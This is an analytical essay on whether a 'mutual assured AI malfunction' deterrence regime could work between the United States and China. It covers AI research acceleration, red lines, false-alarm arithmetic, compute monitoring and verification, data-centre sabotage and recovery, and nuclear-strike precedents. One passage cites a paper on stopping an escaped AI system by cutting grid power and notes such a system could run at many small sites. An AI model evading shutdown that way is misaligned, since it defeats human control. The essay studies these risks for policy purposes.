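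Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress may mean that researchers are working much faster. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so if better algorithms alone explain the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's uncertain guess is that labour has sped up about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of twelve times.

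If that is roughly right, a state could gain a good deal from automated research while people remained nominally in charge. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. A developer might first let AI agents choose the experiments, later let them run the experiments, and finally let them approve the results. No single change would seem to a rival to be worth a war. The developer also wouldn't have to aim at a recursion to start one, since a model trained to be better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

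The red line therefore does poorly on Abecassis's first three conditions. A state might get most of the way to a breakout without crossing it, rivals would struggle to monitor it, and two governments could honestly disagree about where "AI-assisted" ends and "fully autonomous" begins.

The evidence on speed is more favorable to Hendrycks and Khoja. Anthropic's acceleration built up over at least a year, which looks closer to their months or years than to Bostrom's minutes, hours or days. But the last stage could be much faster than the stages before it. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

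Hendrycks and Khoja also defend inexact red lines by noting that laws use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But courts settle what "reasonable" means case by case, and no court could do this for the United States and China. The two governments would themselves have to agree on what the red lines mean, preferably through talks.

Negotiators might at least replace "recursion" with something measurable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Such a number would leave less to argue about. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*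 that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies also measure it internally, so a rival would have to trust the figure, steal it or send inspectors.

Abecassis would rather move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily and would have much more time to respond. But such a line would hold back all advanced AI, including uses that threaten nobody, and give up much of the progress that MAIM is meant to allow.

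### How many alarms would be false?

A simple calculation shows how poor visibility could affect a government's decisions. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival attempts a breakout. If it does, the watching state's intelligence services have an 80% chance of raising the alarm. If it does not, they still have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

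In 1,000 such years, there would be 20 attempted breakouts, and the services would detect 16. In the other 980 years, they would raise 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, about 14%, would be real.

Whether to strike depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss the state would suffer from a breakout, and *C* the cost of striking, including any retaliation. If a strike would certainly work, a government that weighs costs and benefits strikes when

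*qL* > *C*

With *q* at 14%, a government strikes after an alarm if it would lose more than about seven times as much from the breakout as from the attack. A government that feared for its country's survival could easily believe this. Attacking would then be right on its own assumptions, even though the alarm was probably false. If it would lose more than about 220 times as much from the breakout, it would strike even in a year without an alarm, because its services miss one breakout in five and there is still a 0.45% chance that one is under way.

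Fear of nuclear retaliation, by contrast, discourages strikes. If a missile strike on a data centre could start a war almost as bad as the breakout, a 14% chance of a breakout would fall far short of justifying it. Closer espionage and covert sabotage have much milder consequences, so a state would have reason to use them on weak evidence. Under these assumptions, governments would interfere with innocent projects quite often using these milder measures, but would rarely resort to anything close to a missile strike. Even if the rival never attempted a breakout over ten years, there would be a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

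Some improvements in intelligence would help much more than others:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real | Strike if the loss exceeds the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7.1 |
| The services detect every breakout | 17% | 5.9 |
| The yearly chance of a false alarm falls from 10% to 1% | 62% | 1.6 |
| A second, independent source of the same quality also raises the alarm | 57% | 1.8 |
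| The yearly chance of a breakout rises from 2% to 20% | 67% | 1.5 |

While breakouts are rare, a state can make its alarms much more believable by learning to recognise harmless projects, but catching every breakout would barely help. A second source would also help a lot, provided that it does not rely on the same satellite picture or informant as the first. Alarms would become more believable as AI research came closer to running without people, but the state would then have less time to check them.

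### Can threats win inspections?

Inspections are the obvious way to recognise harmless projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because without inspections a state cannot tell whether its rival has crossed the red line, so the rival has little reason to take the threat seriously.

Abecassis describes an unattractive solution in which the state would keep threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival opened its data centres. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. Anything a rival showed under this pressure would also need very careful checking.

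The false-alarm example suggests that a state willing to act on suspicion does not need to know whether its rival has crossed the line. In the example, a rival that is doing nothing wrong still has a 10% chance each year of setting off an alarm. If inspections would cut that to 1%, the rival has a good reason to let inspectors in. The threat of sabotage can therefore lead to inspections before anyone has the information they would provide.

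This rescues the argument, but only by making the leverage depend on the danger of a mistaken attack. A state that promised to strike only on solid proof would be less dangerous to its rivals, but it would also have much less leverage over them. The argument also works best on a rival with nothing to hide, but even an innocent government might refuse to share information in order to protect commercial or military secrets, and its rivals could easily mistake this for guilt.

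### How much can outsiders see?

Monitoring by satellite and supply chain rests on the assumption that dangerous AI needs an enormous amount of computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast some doubt on this in December 2026, when he wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. He still thought computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

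This supports Arnold's complaint about poor indicators. Analysts had overestimated the computing power behind some of the world's best-known AI models, even though the company that made them publishes a good deal about itself. An intelligence service that made the same error would watch only the very largest sites and miss a breakout at a smaller one.

The smaller site might be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can detect most data centres with at least the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100-equivalents). A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated search of satellite images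 found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but about a million could still be unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

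An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months. So a site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find could train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, if its owners had algorithms as good as Anthropic's.

LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the danger depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. A recursion would also need far more computing than one training run, because thousands of AI researchers and their experiments would all use chips.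 For now, a hidden site could more easily copy the state of the art than surpass it.

Better algorithms will make this harder to monitor each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with the earlier red line that Abecassis favours. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues thought this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that new methods of development could weaken it. The ban's threshold is a hundred times lower than Kaplan's figure, which leaves a large margin. But by the same arithmetic, 100 H100s, which fit in the shipping container, could reach 10²⁴ operations in under ten months. The treaty would therefore have to track chips from the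 factory onwards, since nobody could count on finding them later.

A state might be able to attempt a breakout in a large, well-known commercial data centre instead of a hidden site, since satellites would show only the building. Rivals also cannot tell from public products how far a laboratory has got. Kaplan's charts included three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, the last of them clearly more capable than the best model it had released. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this within hours in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Beijing could therefore learn a good deal about Anthropic from public sources, but only what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

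### Are the verification methods ready?

Some of the verification that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for is already possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the available methods, rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable. Inspectors can count chips and examine equipment, as their nuclear counterparts do. But inspections take a lot of labour and are not continuous, so an operator that knew when the inspectors were coming could run a forbidden project between visits. The most demanding audits combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, but other researchers cited in the review judge them "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

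Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and disclose what share goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. Something similar could help a rival distinguish a data centre that serves customers from one that runs a recursion, though a government attempting a breakout would try harder to deceive than a company would.

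Two hostile states would also have to agree on the measuring equipment. A chip that reports on its own activity is little use to a government that suspects the other side of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. These records would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need other methods to confirm that the records were correct and that the work complied with an agreement.

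The closest thing to a working inspection in 2026 was METR's stay at Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic conceded that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It proposed to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also planned to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This is real progress towards the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues want. But Anthropic invited METR in and could redact what METR wrote. A Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Beijing, would meet less goodwill, and neither government would accept a report if the other had removed most of the key evidence.

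## Could sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

If a government spotted a breakout in time, sabotage would probably delay the project by months, or perhaps years if it also cut off the supply of advanced chips. Little in the historical record suggests that sabotage would permanently stop a determined project. The delay depends largely on what the attack destroys, since developers can restore a damaged AI model from a saved copy but must replace destroyed chips and rebuild the data centers that housed them.

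### How fragile is a large AI project?

The largest projects keep huge amounts of equipment in a few places that satellites can see. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend a surface data centre against hypersonic missiles. They also think it implausible that AI companies could keep out a superpower's intelligence services. Closing every security gap might take years of extreme effort, and a company that tried to exclude every potential insider threat would lose many of the foreign researchers it depends on.

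On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, and the Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Roughly 60 services failed or faltered (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and the outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

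The attack is good evidence that data centres are easy to damage, but weaker evidence that sabotage could stop an AI project. A bank's customers notice an outage of a few hours, while a developer who loses a few hours of training loses very little. Iran was also already at war, after a major American and Israeli assault, and its targets lay just across the Gulf. A government considering a peacetime attack on a nuclear power's data centres, thousands of kilometres away, would face a much harder decision, and the attack would be harder to carry out.

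A state could try to protect its project by building the datacenter underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Engineers would struggle to cool the chips, and expanding the site later to hold ten times as many would be even harder. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it afterwards.

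Buildings at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, have taken about two years from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. If a buried site took three to five times as long, it would take six to ten years. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, even two extra years of digging would leave a buried site with less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest one on the surface.

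Money is less of an obstacle than it was when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so a great power that feared for its survival could probably find several hundred billion dollars. A buried site also wouldn't have to match the biggest sites. Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for a training run, a site that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. A recursion would need far more, but a state might be able to shelter a dangerous project well before it could shelter the world's largest supercomputer.

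The chip supply is harder to protect. Only a few companies can make the processors that leading models run on, and Taiwan is central to their production. A state that lost its data centres could rebuild them as fast as new chips arrived, but if the supply stopped, it would have only the chips that had survived.

### What a developer could recover

Covert interference with a model's training may destroy only some of the developer's progress. In his critique for MIRI, Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference long before training ends. They can then resume from the last copy saved before the damage. A developer who discovered the damage after two weeks would lose about two weeks' work, plus the time it took to find the cause. Damage that stayed hidden until the model was finished could waste the whole run, as in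 the case Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, where a sabotaged model turns out lacklustre.

Attacks that destroy hardware remotely have also had limited reach. Abecassis says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. AI hardware varies more and has many different operators, and he expects staff could contain an attack before it spread far, by switching off the power if necessary.

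How long a loss of hardware would set a project back depends on how fast the project was growing. Suppose its stock of chips doubles every *T* months, and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of them. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the project gets back to where it was after

*t* = *T* log₂(1 + *f*)

months. Even if the attack destroyed every chip, the project would recover in *T* months, because in that time it was going to receive as many chips as it already had. The picture changes if the attack also cuts the supply of new chips in the same proportion as the stock. Growth then resumes from whatever survived, and recovery takes *T* log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) months. The table takes *T* to be seven months, the rate at which the record for the largest site has grown.

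| Share of chips destroyed | Months to recover if deliveries continue | Months to recover if deliveries shrink in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 7 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 23 |
| 100% | 7 | Never |

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that the attacker strikes once and spares the sites under construction, where new chips can be installed. They also measure only the time the target needs to regain its old level of computing power, by which point an undamaged rival would have added more. Still, they suggest that a raid on data centres alone would delay the target by at most about the time its computing power takes to double, and that an attacker who wanted a delay of years would also have to disrupt the chip supply or strike repeatedly.

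A project could also move. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could rebuild destroyed data centres or shift training to other facilities, and that new methods increasingly let them spread training across several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus. There would be plenty of capacity to move to, because most of the world's AI chips probably do work other than building the most advanced models, and a government could requisition them in an emergency.

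A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article replied that today's largest projects still need vast computing power in one place, which makes them vulnerable to severe disruption. The same commenter suggested that stealing a model is itself a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft has an advantage over destruction, because the leader cannot reverse a theft by restoring a backup. But theft would not reduce the danger of a reckless project losing control of its AI, and it would leave two states holding the dangerous system instead of one.

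Attacks on power supplies appear on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder, but cutting off the electricity may not stop a project. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system inside the United States by cutting power from the grid, and calls this "at best a weak backstop". In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The authorities might also fail to find the machines in time, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one and could be done at many smaller sites.

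Colgan and colleagues were writing about a government acting lawfully on its own soil, and they expect courts and uncertain legal powers to cause much of the delay. A foreign attacker would ignore those legal limits and could attack the backup supply too. But backup power would still give the operator time to save its work, and the chips would be intact when engineers restored the main supply. A long blackout would work better against training, which needs large sites and a lot of electricity for a long time, than against a finished model that could run almost anywhere.

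### Hundreds of targets

The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND think the threat fails for a more basic reason. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. States could make this even harder by hiding, dispersing and hardening their facilities, which is part of the alternative strategy he favours.

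Epoch AI's surveys support his view if the aim is to disable a whole country's AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so more than half was elsewhere. By November the list had grown to 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, an attacker who destroyed the five largest would remove about 28% of the total capacity of those 99 sites.

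MAIM, however, does not require disabling a whole country. A single company's most advanced project may depend on a few sites, and an attacker who knew which ones could seriously damage it with a few strikes. Mazarr's objection becomes stronger after the first attack, when the project moves and the list of targets grows. By then the attacker would have lost the element of surprise and would have to find the project again in a country mobilized for war.

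Abecassis describes two tabletop war games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. Although players were free to try everything, he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of any such game depend partly on what its designers assume about sabotage.

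Cyberattacks, the option that Hendrycks and colleagues most want states to develop, may also become less effective. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a state-backed project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, while better surveillance could make sabotage by insiders harder. The paper notes that states already find it hard to severely damage a chosen target by hacking, and that few cyberattacks have had a major effect in recent wars. If these milder options disappeared, a state that wanted to sabotage a rival would have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call that situation "dangerously unstable", since a government might fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that it held the rival's best model.

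The outcome depends on a contest between attackers and defenders who will both have advanced AI. The threatened project would be the leading one, so it would probably have better AI than its attackers. This is some reason to expect covert sabotage to get harder as a breakout approaches. But the developer would have to devote computing power and attention to defence, and a state in a hurry might devote too little of either.

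Even successful attacks would not destroy the ideas behind a project. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI improves partly through better algorithms and better chips, neither of which depends on any one cluster of machines. As training gets cheaper and easier to spread out, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced models without giant data centres. The paper therefore predicts that deterrence will slow progress for a while but not halt it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim little more than this, describing a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", though the delay could end at a time no one chose.

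### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have tried to stop dangerous technology by force before. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during wars already under way. As of early 2012, the only two in peacetime were Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

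Scholars have argued over the Osirak raid more than any other case. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024) recounts that Israel first tried to kill Iraqi nuclear scientists and sabotage Iraqi facilities, then escalated to bombing the reactor when that did not achieve enough. The earlier steps had neither stopped the programme nor persuaded Iraq to give it up.

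Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed it but may have made the danger worse. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid probably delayed any bomb that Iraq might have built with reactors, but it made Iraq's leaders want one much more. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was very inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

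Osirak was also something close to a false alarm. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says that Iraq meant the reactor to build expertise, not to produce plutonium for weapons. If a state sabotaged an AI project that was not attempting a breakout, the victim might likewise decide to attempt one in secret.

The brief proposes that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country with only a few facilities may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. One that is halfway there might either give up or rebuild. A country that has mastered the technology can quickly replace what it lost, has powerful people with an interest in continuing, and may now want a deterrent against another attack. Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis, drawn from very few cases. If it holds for AI, the United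 States and China are the worst targets, because both have the researchers, companies and money to start again.

The attacks that did work took place under unusually favourable conditions. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that Israel succeeded against Iraq and Syria because each had concentrated its facilities in one place. In 1991 the United States and its allies had much less success in Iraq because they did not know where all the nuclear plants were. Iran appeared to have learned from this and spread its programme out. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought Iran had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

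Sabotage can also set a project back indirectly, by driving away its suppliers. After the Osirak raid destroyed an Iraqi reactor, France, which had been a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further, and this made it much harder for Iraq to get another reactor. An attack on an AI project might do more lasting harm if it frightened off the foreign companies that supplied its chips, though American chipmakers would be very unlikely to abandon an American project because China had attacked it.

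Iran later became the largest test. American forces bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, and President Trump said they had "obliterated" them. Reuters' *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025) observed the same day that the strikes would test the widely held view that force can delay a determined country's nuclear programme but cannot stop it. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran again by March 2026, so the first campaign had evidently not settled the wider conflict. It is too early to say how the attacks have affected Iran's desire for a bomb.

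Nuclear programmes are an imperfect guide to how sabotage would affect AI projects. Engineers cannot restore a wrecked centrifuge from a backup, as they can a deleted model, which suggests that AI projects would recover faster. But a one-year delay matters more in AI, where the leading models change every few months, than it did in Iraq, where the work took a decade. In the words of the Belfer Center brief, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" A year might be enough to negotiate inspections, or for the attacker to catch up. The threat of losing only a year would do less to deter a state from breaking a treaty.

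### Unequal exposure

The United States and China have very different amounts to lose, although MAIM's name implies that the vulnerability is mutual. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

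| Site | Country | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | United States | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | United States | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 |

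(The table uses Epoch AI's site listings, whose figure for Colossus 2 makes it 18 times the size of Horinger. Cottier and Bye say 14.)

A single strike could destroy more computing power in the United States than in China, because Colossus 2 has 18 times the computing power of Horinger. But the United States would also have far more left. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August 2026, 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold had gone to Horinger, where they are the main chip, so losing the site would hurt China badly.

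China would also find it much harder to replace what it lost. American export controls restrict its access to the best foreign chips, and its own industry is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. In the earlier table, an American project might recover at the speed in the middle column, while a Chinese one could be closer to the right-hand column. American chip exports would change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also give China a reserve to draw on after sabotage.

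The export controls on chips provide some of the best evidence of how a hardware shortage affects AI development. They have kept China's computing power far below America's for years, which no raid on a data centre could do. Yet Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind in AI capabilities. Following a leader is easier than leading, so a similar shortage might slow an American project more. But if such a large disadvantage in chips delays a country by only months, an attack that destroyed half of a project's hardware would be unlikely to stop it.

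The United States is also vulnerable because its AI developers depend on chips made in Taiwan. A Chinese attack or blockade there could cut off new chips for far longer than any strike in Tennessee could disrupt a project, but it would turn the sabotage of an AI project into a war over Taiwan. China has no way to restrict America's chip supply that is as mild as the export licences Washington can use against China.

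These differences matter because the state that is behind has the most reason to use the threat. If China were six months behind, an attack that delayed the leading American project by six months could eliminate the lead, even though the project survived. But if the United States retaliated with a similar attack, China would lose a larger share of its chips and wait longer for new ones, and could end up further behind than before it attacked.

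## What would happen if the threat were tested?

Delaney estimates that a Chinese threat to sabotage an American breakout would probably fail. He assumes that the United States is ahead and gives three conditions for sabotage, or the fear of it, to hold the country back. First, China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, with the Communist Party driven out or the country no longer a great power. Delaney puts the chance of this at about 70%. China would then have to act, and do enough damage to delay American AI development by at least six months, which he gives a 60% chance if the first condition is met. Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war, which he gives a 60% chance if China acts. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the United States is held back.

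The remaining 75% contains some very different outcomes, which follow from the same figures:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not sabotage effectively | 28% |
| China sabotages, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China sabotages, and the United States backs down | 25% |

For every three cases in which the threat works, there are two in which China attacks and the United States carries on anyway. Such an attack need not lead to war, since the United States might repair the damage and keep building, but it is the most likely way for a war to start.

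These three probabilities are one person's rough judgements, and the overall estimate depends heavily on them. If each were 80%, the threat would work about half the time, and if each were 40%, it would work about 6% of the time.

### Would China expect to lose everything?

Delaney expects a recursion to take long enough for China's spies to notice, and China would have reason for alarm whether or not the United States kept control of the result.

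Spies can report what a rival has built much more easily than they can predict the effects of a technology nobody has used. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might see the danger too late. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage and regarded the race as gradual.

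Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem underlies much of this debate, doubts that China would have so much to fear. In the Perry World House collection, he argues that a disarming strike on a nuclear power would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and the attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. The defender would also adapt, and could build decoys, move its missile submarines into inland lakes or even hide warheads in the attacker's own country. Faster economic growth wouldn't give the leader much military power over a nuclear state either. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

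If Beijing reasoned like Fearon, it would rarely feel threatened enough to attack. If the chance that Beijing expects to lose its power is 20% rather than Delaney's 70%, and his other figures stay the same, his total falls to about 7%. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can actually do. Delaney's 70% is a forecast of what Chinese leaders will believe, and he expects them to pay much more attention to AI as its effects become visible.

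### Would it act?

A government that expected to lose its sovereignty would accept large risks to keep it. Mueller cites Japan, which went into a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race.

China would also be tempted to let the Americans do the pioneering work and copy it instead. Mueller points out that sabotage could then be counterproductive, because it would disrupt the research China hoped to steal. Copying would stop working if a recursion opened a gap too quickly, or if China had too few chips to make full use of a stolen model.

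The attacks China would be most willing to make are also the least likely to cause a six-month delay. Delaney lists methods ranging from hacking and anonymous sabotage, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions, and he thinks China is much less likely to use those near the end of the list. But a developer can often recover from the milder attacks within weeks. Missiles could do more lasting damage, but Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. A strike meant only to destroy a data centre might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

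A figure of 60% therefore looks high for a peacetime crisis. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish, as Delaney says, though AI might have had little to do with causing that war.

### The strike Washington decided against

American leaders faced a related choice from 1960 to 1964, as China approached its first nuclear test. President Kennedy considered a Chinese bomb a grave danger, and his officials studied ways to prevent one, including air strikes and covert sabotage. In July 1963, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether Moscow would act against China's programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

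The following year, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. A strike would probably delay China's program by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure it had found all the important sites. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October. American intelligence analysts had judged in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, and they were surprised that the bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

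American restraint in 1964 is a reason to doubt that China would carry out a threat of sabotage. The United States did not attack China's nuclear program, even though it had overwhelming nuclear superiority and China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China, by contrast, would be attacking a stronger nuclear power. The Soviet Union also held back in 1969, after its officials had asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

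The comparison is imperfect because Delaney's 60% applies only if Chinese leaders already expect to lose their power. Few American officials believed that a Chinese bomb would cause the United States a comparable loss, and by the time they had to decide, they were largely calmer about it than Kennedy had been. Chinese leaders might also persuade themselves that they could tolerate an American superintelligence, especially once they had studied the alternatives.

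### Would Washington give way?

If China did attack and set American AI development back by many months, there would be some reason to expect a compromise, based on Fearon's account of nuclear crises in the Perry World House collection. He writes that before nuclear weapons, an intense conflict between great powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, he argues, it resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can win.

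China would be trying to survive as a great power, while the United States would be seeking supremacy. Delaney doubts that supremacy is a priority for the American public, which would certainly want to avoid a nuclear war. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also agree to restrain its own AI projects in exchange for an American slowdown. An American president could then accept the deal and explain it as a response to safety concerns.

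An attack could also make compromise harder for American leaders, who would worry that giving way once would invite more demands. Delaney accepts that hawks might prevail because negotiating looked weak. Officials might also think China was bluffing, since many of its "final warnings" have come to nothing. Even after the first cyberattack, they might wrongly assume that China would go no further.

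Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that would make American retreat still less likely. The United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation. This might well discourage China from attacking. But if China attacked anyway, a president who had promised to retaliate would find it much harder to negotiate.

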